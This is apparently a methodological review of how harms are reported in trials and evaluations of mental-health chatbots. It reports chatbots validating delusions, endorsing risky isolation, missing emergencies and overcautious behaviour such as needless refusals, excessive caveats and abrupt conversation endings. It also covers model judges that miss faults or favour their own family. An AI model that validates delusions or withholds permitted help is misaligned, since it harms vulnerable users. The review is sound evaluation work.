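| 6a | Full definitions of all planned outcomes, harms included, with how and when they measured them | Items 14 and 15; item 15 is about harms |
| 6c | Whether and how they identified outcomes they had not planned, and how they selected them | Item 10 covers unplanned outcomes without mentioning harms |
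| 11a | Who did not know participants' groups, including the people who assessed harms | Item 20a, no mention of harms |
| 12a | Statistical methods for benefits and harms | Item 21a, harms included |
| 13a | How many people they randomised, treated and analysed, for benefits and harms | Item 22a, for the primary outcome only |
| 14a | Dates of recruitment and follow-up, for benefits and harms | Item 23a, harms included |
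| 16 | The number of people in each analysis of benefits and harms, and any exclusions | Item 26, for primary and secondary outcomes |
| 17a2 | Why they left out any outcome, and where to find the data | No equivalent |
| 17b | Absolute and relative effects, for benefits and harms | Item 26, for yes-or-no primary and secondary outcomes |
| 17c | Zero events, if they observed no harms | No equivalent |
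| 20 | Limitations, including bias from how they collected or reported harms | Item 30, no mention of harms |
| 24 | Where to find the protocol and additional data on harms | Items 3 and 4, no mention of harms |

Item 27 of the new checklist is a clear improvement in one respect, because it now covers all harms, not only important ones. But it also brings back the phrase "unintended events", which the harms standard advises against. In the longer explanation, Hopewell and colleagues restore much of what the checklist lacks. They ask researchers to report deaths and withdrawals due to harm in each group, to report zeros for harms they looked for systematically but did not find, and to separate harms they looked for systematically from those they did not. A team that works only from the 30 checklist items could miss all of this, so it makes sense to use the 2022 standard as well.

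### Applying the items to a chatbot

Junqueira and colleagues wrote for trials of any treatment and set no rules for chatbots, so applying their items to one takes some inference.

For a harm that researchers measure in every participant, a full definition under item 6a includes the type of harm, the instrument, the measure for each person, the method of summarising the group's results and the time point. In a chatbot trial, the harm could be deterioration in depression, measured as each person's change in PHQ-9 score from baseline and summarised as the proportion of people whose score has risen by at least 6 points at week eight.

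Unsafe replies would need an equally full definition, since a word like "inappropriate" is too vague. A usable definition might list advice to change a medication dose, agreement with a delusion, and failure to respond to a clear statement of suicidal intent, and specify what happens when two reviewers disagree. Because the same message can get a good reply one time and a dangerous one the next, tests before the trial can't replace counting the unsafe replies that participants actually received.

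Item 6c matters because many unplanned harms in a chatbot trial will come up in conversations with the chatbot. A participant may tell it that she has stopped taking her tablets and never mention this to the researchers. The trial report would have to explain who read the conversations, whether they read all of them and, if not, how they chose which to read. A control group given a workbook or put on a waiting list has no transcripts, so the report should include harms that staff found only in transcripts but leave them out of the comparison between groups.

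The transcripts also complicate item 11a, because they reveal the participant's group to the people who assess harms. A team could address this in two stages. First, a colleague would remove any reference to the chatbot from a summary of the event, and outside assessors would use that summary to decide whether the event was serious. Other staff would then read the conversation to judge whether the chatbot contributed.

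Under item 12a, researchers also explain how they grouped events before analysing them. Junqueira and colleagues warn that grouping can hide an important harm among lesser ones, for example migraine among headaches. A category such as "mood symptoms" could likewise hide new suicidal thoughts among dozens of reports of a bad day. The team should set its categories before anyone sees the results.

Items 13a and 16 cover which participants are counted. Drug researchers often analyse harms in a "safety population" of everyone who took at least one dose. A chatbot trial would do better to compare everyone in their assigned groups and use the number of active users only as the denominator for unsafe replies. Limiting the chatbot group to people who sent at least one message can bias the comparison, because those who never open the chatbot may be the most depressed, and nobody can identify the matching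 people on a waiting list and remove them too.

#### When the model changes during the trial

For a chatbot, the dates of follow-up (item 14a) can determine which product the trial tested. Suppose a trial recruits from January to June, each participant uses the chatbot for eight weeks, and the developer replaces the model on 1 April. People who joined in January used only the old model, those who joined in mid-April used only the new one, and those who joined in March used both. The overall result then reflects a mixture of the two models that no future user will encounter.

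The trial can still be informative because control participants joined throughout. The researchers can compare the groups among people who finished before the update, and separately among people who joined after it. Each comparison is still randomised but involves fewer people. Comparing unsafe replies before and after the update gives weaker evidence, since the later participants may have talked about different things.

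Developers should fix a dangerous fault during the trial, even though freezing the model throughout would keep the comparison clean. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to report important changes to a trial, including changes to the intervention, with their timing and reasons, and to say whether each change was planned. If the developer changed the chatbot because it had encouraged a participant to fast, for example, the report should describe that reply so that readers don't mistake an emergency repair for routine maintenance.

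#### Results, zeros and access to data

Relative and absolute effects (item 17b) make sense for deterioration because researchers can measure it in both groups. Junqueira and colleagues advise caution with either kind of comparison for harms that nobody actively looked for. If the control group uses a workbook, it receives no replies, so the report can give only a count and a rate of unsafe replies from the language model. A comparison would be possible if the control group used a scripted chatbot.

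The wording of item 17c is too loose, because a team that never looked for harms could truthfully report that it observed none. The item's explanation is stricter and limits the request to harms that researchers planned to measure and assessed systematically. A good report of a chatbot trial would therefore state that none of the 180 people who answered a question about suicide attempts had made one, rather than that no suicide attempts occurred, which the researchers do not know.

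Item 17a2 addresses a common omission. If the protocol included a loneliness scale but the article has no room for its scores, the researchers should explain in one sentence why the results are missing and where to find them. On Item 24, Junqueira and colleagues say researchers should ideally also share anonymised data on each participant. Hopewell and colleagues show why this matters by citing a reanalysis of individual data from six trials of the drug gabapentin, in which researchers found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

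Chatbot transcripts are much harder to share than questionnaire scores, because a detailed account of a divorce can identify someone even without names. A team could publish its coded events, its definition of an unsafe reply, and the model's standing instructions. It could then let approved researchers read the transcripts under supervision.

Under item 20, authors should discuss whether their data on harms are as reliable as their data on benefits. In a chatbot trial, they should also say which version of the model the findings apply to, how closely staff supervised it, and how many conversations nobody read.

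### Errors, versions and human oversight

Three other guidelines deal more directly with software. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, add 14 items to CONSORT for trials of AI systems. Under this extension, CONSORT-AI, researchers should name the version they tested and state whether it changed during the trial and, if so, how and why. They should also describe how people handled the system's inputs, what expertise those people needed, and how the system's output affected decisions about care.

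Under the harms item in CONSORT-AI, researchers must report the results of any error analysis and how they identified the errors, or justify not doing an analysis. Liu and colleagues included the item because AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee and could be catastrophic at scale. They leave researchers to define an error, which is easier in the fields they mainly had in mind, such as diagnosis and triage, than in therapy. A biopsy can confirm that software missed a tumour on a scan, but two good therapists may disagree about whether a reply to a grieving man was a mistake.

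Liu and colleagues recognised some of these limits. They excluded systems that keep learning from new data during use, for lack of real examples in health care at the time, and wrote that the guideline would need revisiting as "AI as therapy" emerged. A chatbot that does not learn from its users can raise the same difficulty, because its supplier can update the underlying model at any time.

Eysenbach (2011) anticipated this problem in *CONSORT-EHEALTH*, the oldest of the three guidelines. He asks researchers to report the date or version of a web-based or mobile intervention, and whether it changed in major ways during the trial or the developers had "frozen" it. They should also report how much participants used the product, with a graph of how many people in each group were still logging in over time. If harmful effects appear, researchers should follow up with qualitative work on why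 they happened.

Eysenbach was mainly concerned that people stop using such products. A graph of logins shows who has left but not who is talking to a chatbot all night, and average session length can be misleading because some people never log out. For a chatbot, it would be sensible to report the heaviest users separately, including how many people exceeded a stated number of hours and what happened to them.

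The most recent guideline, CHART, covers studies in which researchers put health questions to generative chatbots and grade the answers. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask for the model's name, version and release date, the dates and places of the queries, and all the replies. Researchers should also report any check on whether the chatbot gives consistent answers, whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading, and their evaluation of potentially harmful, biased or misleading answers. In an earlier review of 137 such studies, most articles did not give enough information to identify the model. The product name is not enough, because the same chatbot name can stand for different models over time, as *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* points out.

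Huo and colleagues state that CHART does not apply to randomised trials, but until they publish extensions, they encourage researchers to combine it with the guideline for their study design. In a trial, CHART seems most useful for reviewing replies. Its emphasis on consistency suggests that after an unsafe reply, staff could send the same conversation to the same version of the model 100 times. If 40 of the new replies are also unsafe, the developer has a systematic fault to repair. If none are, the problem may be rare, but it still affected the person who received the original reply.

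CHART covers the people who grade replies but has no item on staff who watch live conversations. That information fits best under item 24a of CONSORT 2025, which covers how researchers actually delivered the intervention and who was involved. A chatbot trial would report there how many conversations staff read and how soon, how often they stepped in, and whether they did so before or after the participant saw the reply.

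### A worked example

Suppose researchers randomise 400 adults with depression to a generative chatbot or a digital workbook for eight weeks, with 200 in each group. The protocol recommends three half-hour sessions a week. Every week, the team asks everyone the same questions about serious adverse events and suicide attempts, and phones people who don't answer. Two reviewers read all the chatbot's replies. Twelve people in the chatbot group never open it, which leaves 188 users. The developer updates the model partway through the trial.

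| | Chatbot | Workbook | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessed systematically in both groups** | | | | |
| Deterioration: PHQ-9 score at least 6 points higher at week 8 | 9 of 180 (5.0%) | 17 of 170 (10.0%) | −5.0 (−10.5 to 0.5) | 0.50 (0.23 to 1.09) |
| At least one serious adverse event | 3 of 190 (1.6%), 4 events | 2 of 186 (1.1%), 2 events | 0.5 (−2.4 to 3.6) | 1.47 (0.25 to 8.69) |
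| Suicide attempt | 0 of 190 | 0 of 186 | 0 (−2.0 to 2.0) | Cannot be calculated |
| Death | 0 of 190 | 0 of 186 | 0 (−2.0 to 2.0) | Cannot be calculated |
| **Volunteered by participants** | | | | |
| Left the trial and gave a harm as the reason | 5 people | 2 people | Not compared | Not compared |
| **Unsafe replies** | | | | |
| People who received at least one | 9 of 188 (4.8%) | Not applicable | | |
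| Replies judged unsafe | 12 of 24,000 (0.05%) | Not applicable | | |
| **Off-protocol use** | | | | |
| More than two hours with the chatbot in one day | 22 of 188 (11.7%) | Not applicable | | |
| Talked to another chatbot about their feelings | 26 of 172 (15.1%) | 31 of 165 (18.8%) | | |
| **Missing data** | | | | |
| No PHQ-9 score at week 8 | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 30 of 200 (15.0%) | | |

(The interval for the difference in deterioration comes from the standard formula. Those for the rarer events use Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts.)

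The denominators differ from row to row because people skip questionnaires, and a single figure of 200 per group would hide this. The table would also need a supplement describing each serious adverse event, including those the researchers considered unrelated to the chatbot.

The relative risk of deterioration with the chatbot is 0.50, but the interval for the difference in rates runs from 10.5 percentage points lower to 0.5 points higher, which is too uncertain to say that the chatbot halved deterioration. The missing scores add to the doubt. If the five chatbot users and two workbook users who left because of a harm all lacked a final score, and the researchers count them as having deteriorated, the rates become 14 of 185 (7.6%) for the chatbot and 19 of 172 (11.0%) for the workbook. The difference shrinks to −3.5 points, with an interval from −9.5 to 2.6.

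The extreme assumptions give a much wider range. If every missing chatbot user had deteriorated and no missing workbook user had, the chatbot group would be 6 points worse than the workbook group. Under the opposite assumption, it would be 19 points better. Neither assumption is plausible, but a reader should know that the result depends on the 50 people whose final scores are missing.

The overall rate of one unsafe reply in 2,000 may also mislead, because it combines replies from before and after the update. Suppose the old model wrote 15,000 of the replies, three of them unsafe, and the new model wrote 9,000, nine of them unsafe. The rate then rose from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000 after the update. One or two participants with unusual conversations could account for the increase, so the report should state how many people received the nine unsafe replies. Still, anyone deciding whether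 to release the chatbot needs the new model's rate, because that is the model they would release.

Next to the result on benefit, the abstract could carry a summary of harms like this:

> Among people with a final score, depression had worsened by at least 6 PHQ-9 points in 9 of 180 in the chatbot group and 17 of 170 in the workbook group (difference −5.0 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −10.5 to 0.5; relative risk 0.50, 0.23 to 1.09). Another 20 people in the chatbot group and 30 in the workbook group had no final score. Weekly questions and follow-up calls identified serious adverse events in 3 of 190 people in the chatbot group and 2 of 186 in the workbook group, with no deaths or suicide attempts. The chatbot sent 24,000 replies, of which 12 were unsafe and went to 9 of its 188 users. Its model changed during the trial. The trial was too small and too short to rule out uncommon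 or delayed harms.

The first two sentences include what Junqueira and colleagues ask for in an abstract. The count of unsafe replies is not part of their standard and is closer to the error analysis in CONSORT-AI. The summary is longer than "the chatbot was safe and well tolerated", but it is still only three sentences.

### Objections to the standard

Reporting rules do not make anyone measure harm. A team that never asked participants anything can satisfy item 15 of CONSORT 2025 by writing that it assessed harms non-systematically. The poor uptake of the 2004 checklist is another reason to doubt that such rules are enough. There is some evidence that they improve reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They acknowledge that this does not prove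 endorsement was the cause, and more complete reporting does not improve poor measurements.

The standard can make a lack of measurement visible. Junqueira and colleagues want the abstract to state when researchers did not assess harms. Few developers would want to report this about their own chatbot, so the requirement gives them a reason to ask participants about harms. But by the time anyone writes the abstract, it is too late to ask. Funders and ethics committees could have more influence by requesting a blank harms table with the protocol. If the team cannot explain how it will collect the data for a row, it still has time to add a question.

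The burden on small trials is a more practical worry. Several experts consulted on the 2022 revision feared that adding harms would make the main checklist too long. In response, the developers drafted a combined version and found that most items needed only minor wording changes. Similarly, most of the harms table above uses data a competent team would already have, and the details can go in an online supplement.

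Reading the conversations takes the most time. At ten seconds per reply, 24,000 replies would take each reviewer about 67 hours, which is a lot for a student project. A pilot study with 15 users who chat at the same rate would produce fewer than 2,000 replies, or just over five hours of reading. Larger trials could review a random sample as well as everything their software flags. The harms standard does not require a team to read every reply, provided that it reports what it read.

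The last objection is that looking for harm may cause it, or at least increase reports of it. Junqueira and colleagues accept that telling people about possible harms can increase reporting through the nocebo effect, and that the wording of consent forms may contribute. But they consider underreporting more likely than overreporting, and the record of digital mental health trials gives little reason to disagree.

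Asking both groups the same questions removes part of the problem. Suppose 10% of chatbot users and 5% of workbook users would have headaches anyway, and the weekly questions lead another 5% of each group to report one. The reported rates become 15% and 10%. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but the relative risk falls from 2 to 1.5, which is another reason to report both measures.

This works only if the questions affect both groups equally. That is more likely when the control group uses a scripted chatbot, as in the Woebot trial, than when it uses a workbook.

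## Applying the standard to evaluations of general assistants

Developers can release a general assistant without running a trial. They and outside researchers with access to the model test it on written or simulated conversations instead. An evaluation can cover thousands of conversations in a few days, including crises that no trial could ethically provoke. But it has no participants, so the harms standard needs some changes.

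### Single messages and scripts

The simplest test sends the model one message and grades the reply. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, from routine problems to emergencies. A language model turned each case into a message containing every relevant fact, and each chatbot judged how soon the person needed help. The chatbots underrated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Of all 786 wrong answers, 763 (97.1%) overrated the urgency.

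The test messages had a median length of 564 words. Someone in a crisis may write only a few words and mention the most important fact much later, or never. The test therefore measures how chatbots judge complete information. Weilnhammer and colleagues recommend testing next whether chatbots can draw that information out in conversation.

A researcher can also play the user. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to endorse two bad ideas from each. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room talking only to AI friends. None supported a manic boy's wish to try cocaine. The chatbots coped much better with ideas that sound dangerous than with one that sounds like self-care. (The article gives the total as 19 endorsements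 out of 60, but the figures in its tables add up to 20.)

For longer conversations, researchers often write the user's messages in advance. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripts with 12 user messages each. The user begins by sounding lonely, curious or anxious. From the fourth message he develops a delusion, such as that he is a messiah or that the AI loves him, and from the seventh he believes it more firmly. In the last three messages he plans to act on it and wants help. The scripts come in pairs. In one script he states his beliefs and plans openly, and in the other he hides them behind requests that look harmless.

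Eight models answered the scripts, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored their replies. A reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if it agreed with or elaborated on it. The average was 0.91, which Au Yeung and colleagues interpret as a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. Together with the standard deviation of 0.88, this average implies that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 22% were neutral and 35% agreed with or elaborated on it. A count of replies at each score would have been more informative than the average, which on its own suggests that most replies were neutral.

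In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested outside help. Results were worse with the indirect scripts and varied widely between models. Of the six replies scored for suggesting help, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested it in an average of 4.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.69. Their developers have since replaced both models.

A script makes comparisons fair because every model receives the same user messages. But those messages don't change in response to what the model writes. If a model's reply to the seventh message would persuade a real user to phone his sister, the eighth message stays the same.

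### Simulated users

To simulate a user who reacts to the chatbot, researchers have a second language model play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SIM-VAIL. It combines five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan or an exclusive bond with the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting characters had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and news outlets covered it, including Becker's Behavioral Health in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

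A model judge scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy characters who wanted the same six things got less concerning replies. This supports the study's main idea that ordinary supportiveness can become harmful when it reinforces a person's illness. For example, reassuring most worried people is kind, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may need more reassurance each time.

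Scores also rose as conversations went on. The chatbots may have drifted, or the simulated users may have pushed harder, since their instructions were to provoke a failure. Another experiment gives some support to the first explanation. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, replies over the next five turns were less concerning, though by only about 0.4 points on average.

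Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, went further and simulated the patient's state of mind. They created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder and ran 369 therapy sessions with six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini. After each exchange, software updated the patient's ratings for hopelessness, confidence and similar qualities on five-point scales. The researchers based their definitions of harm partly on the Negative Effects Questionnaire, so this evaluation is unusually close to a trial in what it tries to measure. They found that some chatbots validated delusions and failed to calm suicidal patients.

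A rise in a simulated patient's hopelessness is only a prediction of what a real patient would feel. Steenstra and colleagues note that no study has shown that assessments with actors playing patients, a much older method in medical training, can predict whether real patients will get worse. They raise this as a criticism of human testers, but it also applies to simulated patients until someone compares the predictions with real outcomes.

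Ten turns is a short time for a delusion to develop. That is acceptable in a screening test, but some researchers now simulate longer periods. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) covers 15 models over 30 simulated days of emerging psychosis, with four people evaluating the replies. The models followed four distinct paths, each potentially harmful in a different way. A single average score would have hidden these differences.

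### Can a model grade the replies?

Few teams can afford to have clinicians read thousands of conversations, so language models do most of the grading. In the SIM-VAIL study, 27 clinicians contributed 488 ratings to check the model judge. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and only 0.41 with one another's, so the judge agreed with a clinician about as well as a second clinician would have. This is reassuring about the judge, but the clinicians often disagreed about what counts as a "concerning" reply, which casts some doubt on the concept itself.

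Narrower definitions seem to help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluation for chatbots used for mental health support. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement in the VERA-MH validation study was 0.77 between clinicians and 0.81 between the model judge and the clinicians' consensus.

A model judge can be highly accurate and still miss many faults. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* tested one on 100 conversations written by clinicians. Its accuracy exceeded 90% in every category, but its sensitivity, the share of real faults it found, ranged from 55% to 100%. This is possible because most conversations do not contain any given fault. If 11 of 100 conversations contain one and the judge finds six without raising false alarms,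 it classifies 95 conversations correctly but misses nearly half of the faults.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. In SIM-VAIL, Claude models played both the user and the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02. When the researchers gave both roles to GPT-5, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favouritism does not explain Sonnet's lead, because the next-best model had scored 3.02. But that score came from the Claude-run test, and the comparison would be fair only if both models had gone through both tests.

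### What developers publish

AI companies report their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. It also covers needless refusals and has separate tests for users under 18, including one on emotional reliance. OpenAI built its main set of test conversations around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor across all the safety evaluations.

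Mental health tests of general assistants have mostly focused on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a public benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), on the model GPT-6.1 Terra, had separate sections for this benchmark and for conversations with adversarial simulated users.

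Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. On Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's first message) improved its behaviour. For the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that replies about suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and largely addressed this by changing the claude.ai instructions. Other companies that build apps on these models write their own instructions, so their users would not automatically benefit from the changes.

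Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers a model older than the current Gemini 4, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its method of evaluating content safety. This avoids repetition, but readers need both cards to interpret a content safety result.

These are companies' reports on their own products. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published an independent evaluation covering over 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 model variants from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which helped make the simulations realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that most researchers test. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled when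 suicide came up in creative writing or role-play.

### The harms items in evaluation terms

Most of what a trial report should say about harms has a counterpart in an evaluation.

| In a trial | In an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Full definition of each harm | The exact rule for an unsafe reply, including the score at which it counts |
| Planned and unplanned harms | Categories chosen before testing, and a way to find faults outside them |
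| Assessors who do not know participants' groups | Judges who do not know which model wrote the reply |
| People left out of the analysis | Conversations that crashed, stopped early or gave no usable reply |
| Dates of follow-up and changes to the intervention | Model version, test dates, standing instructions, and whether the test used the app |
| Number of participants | Numbers of distinct situations, conversations and replies |
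| Outcomes left out of the report | Tests that the evaluators ran but did not publish, or dropped since the last model |
| Zero events | Zeros, with the number of attempts and the judge's sensitivity |

**Case definition.** OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) counts a reply as passing if it contains nothing the company's policy disallows. A cold or useless reply to a desperate person could pass that test. The pass rate could also change if the company rewrote the policy, even if the model stayed the same. A report should therefore include the rule, preferably with examples of replies that just pass and just fail.

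**Unexpected harms.** Clark planned to count how often chatbots endorsed bad ideas, but also noticed that six of the ten did not suggest telling an adult when a 14-year-old boy described a 24-year-old teacher's romantic interest in him. Only three endorsed a date with the teacher, so some of those six must have opposed it and passed the planned test. Automated judges score only the categories someone has given them, which is a good reason for people to read a sample of conversations without a checklist.

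For one part of the triage study, two researchers classified 240 recommendations without knowing which chatbot had written them, what the right answers were, or how anyone else had classified them. Masking judges this way is easier than masking in a trial because software can remove the model's name, though the writing style may still reveal which model it was.

**Excluded conversations.** The same study reports what happened to every missing answer. At first 26 of 1,680 were unavailable, mostly because of timeouts or software that failed to read the reply. The researchers recovered all but six, which came from two Grok models they could no longer access. According to the study's totals, five of those six concerned emergencies. Counting all the missing answers as errors raises the share of underrated emergencies from 5.5% to 6.7%.

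**Version and date.** The GPT-5 addendum compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a set of difficult mental health conversations, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. A researcher who reported testing only "GPT-5" could have meant either version. Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

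*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) reports 157,054 exchanges between simulated users and four models. The exchanges come from 2,160 scenarios, which the researchers modelled on 18 reported cases of harm. In judging how strong this evidence is on how models handle the full variety of human crises, the 18 cases may be a better denominator than the 157,054 exchanges.

The triage study's 415 emergency answers came from 15 chatbots answering the same 28 emergencies, so they were not independent. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for this, and their 95% confidence interval around 5.5% runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

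**Omitted results.** Evaluators often retire a test once models score near the top, which is sensible for measuring progress. But a later model could get worse on that test without anyone outside the company knowing. Evaluators could keep reporting results from retired tests in an appendix. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated change log, which notes, for example, that the company corrected its scores on a general health benchmark after finding an error in the set-up. Trial reports would benefit from a similar log.

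None of Clark's ten chatbots endorsed cocaine, but with ten attempts the upper 95% limit on the endorsement rate is about 26%. The limit also depends on the judge's sensitivity. If a judge that detects 55% of faults finds none in 300 independent conversations, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 1.8%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge.

### From an unsafe reply to an injured person

Even an evaluation that meets all these requirements counts replies. To estimate how many people a general assistant harms through unsafe replies, one needs three probabilities:

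people harmed = users × chance of a risky situation × chance of an unsafe reply in that situation × extra chance of injury from that reply

The last factor is "extra" because some people in a crisis would be harmed whatever the assistant wrote. If 12% of people are injured after an unsafe reply and 2% would have been injured after a good one, the unsafe reply adds 10 percentage points to the risk of injury.

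Take two invented assistants, each with a million users a month. The risky situation is that someone discloses suicidal thoughts.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who disclose suicidal thoughts | 0.2%, or 2,000 people | 0.6%, or 6,000 people |
| Of these, users who get an unsafe reply | 5%, or 100 people | 2%, or 120 people |
| Extra chance of injury from the reply | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
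| People harmed | 10 | 12 |

An evaluation would rank B well ahead, with 2% unsafe replies against 5%. But B harms more people, because its warmer manner leads three times as many users to confide in it. This doesn't show that B is the worse product, because the calculation leaves out benefits. B also gives good replies to 5,880 people in distress and may help some of them.

Tests measure only the second factor. Companies can estimate the first from their conversation records, although outsiders usually can't. Nobody has a good estimate of the third, the extra chance of injury. With the same test result, A would harm one person a month if that extra chance were 1 percentage point, and 50 people a month if it were 50 points.

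The measured rate of unsafe replies depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose an assistant gives unsafe replies to 1% of plain disclosures and 30% of veiled ones. If nine in ten real disclosures are plain, the rate in everyday use is 3.9%. A test with equal numbers of each would give 15.5%. Difficult tests are useful for finding faults and comparing models, but multiplying their error rates by the number of users does not show how many people would receive unsafe replies in everyday use.

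The formula also omits harms that involve no unsafe reply, such as lost sleep. A count of unsafe replies usually excludes cases where the assistant wrongly withheld help.

### Harm from too much caution

A model that answered every mention of sadness with a helpline number would score very well on a test that counted only dangerous replies. But it would be useless to most of the people who wrote to it, and some might stop looking for help.

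Suhas and colleagues tested four models on two established treatments. One was prolonged exposure, in which a person with post-traumatic stress disorder retells the trauma in detail and stays with the distress until it becomes more bearable. The models acknowledged the patient's feelings almost perfectly. But in the most severe of the 250 scenarios, three of the four scored 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients who needed to continue, offered false reassurance and gave crisis numbers during a controlled exercise. The other treatment was a cognitive behavioural therapy exercise. One model's score for completing the task fell from 92% to 71% when the content became more severe.

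*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* measured departures from a treatment protocol on written scenarios, with three language models as judges. It did not measure harm to patients, so its title goes beyond its results. To show that safety training caused the departures, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without that training.

It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to general assistants. In prolonged exposure, a therapist has assessed the patient and will see them again next week. Someone who starts describing an assault to ChatGPT has neither safeguard, so a reply that brings them back to the present may be the right one, even though it would be a fault in a language-model intervention that claims to deliver the treatment.

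The triage study gives clearer evidence of overcaution, because 46% of the chatbots' valid answers were too urgent. On average, they chose the right level for only 19.6% of people who needed an assessment within a week. Sending someone to an emergency department unnecessarily is usually better than missing an emergency, but it wastes time and money. People who receive several false alarms may also ignore the next warning.

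Abrupt refusals are another concern. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compare a chatbot that stops talking once suicide comes up to a therapist who walks out of the room. They cite research in which ending therapy early was associated with worse outcomes, and crisis-line studies in which callers often improved while someone stayed with them. They acknowledge that this evidence does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. It is still a good reason to test ways of ending a conversation rather than count every refusal as a success.

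Evaluators can test for overcaution by defining it as a separate fault and including suitable cases. For example, a widow who writes that she misses her husband and can't see the point of cooking for one should get a reply about missing him and cooking alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both report needless refusals, but a reply that doesn't refuse can still contain so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also counts excessive caveats as part of the problem.

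### Whole conversations and real people

Morrin and colleagues argue that most evaluations examine the wrong part of a conversation. In the cases that worry clinicians, people drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes across hundreds of exchanges. A test that grades only the last reply does not show when the conversation began to go wrong. They want evaluators to assess the whole dialogue, report how risk changes from turn to turn, and check short tests against much longer conversations.

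If 99% of a model's replies are safe and each is independent of the others, a 40-turn conversation has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of containing at least one unsafe reply. In practice, replies are not independent, because each one depends on the conversation so far. In a 40-turn evaluation that Morrin and colleagues describe, OpenAI found that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable, a difference that single-message tests could not have revealed.

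Their second, more radical argument is that even a perfect analysis of transcripts would be insufficient, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind. One person who writes that the radio is sending him messages may be terrified and about to act, while another may have lived quietly with the idea for years. Evaluators should therefore measure how certain people are of a belief after conversations, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel, how strongly they want to keep talking, and how they sleep that night. Morrin and colleagues also propose that patients donate transcripts, with consent, so that researchers can link them to hospital admissions and other records.

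This would begin to supply the missing third factor. But it would be slow, and the developer might replace the model twice before a study of sleep and delusions finished. Linking intimate conversations to medical records also creates a serious privacy risk.

Simulation avoids these problems. It also lets researchers test how a chatbot that they suspect will encourage suicide responds to a suicidal user, which no trial could ethically do with real people. Rare situations are also easier to study in simulation. A trial with 200 chatbot users might include only a few people who disclose a plan to harm themselves, but a simulation can repeat that disclosure 3,000 times. If no reply is unsafe, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe replies in that situation is 0.1%, assuming that the judge misses nothing and the repetitions are independent.

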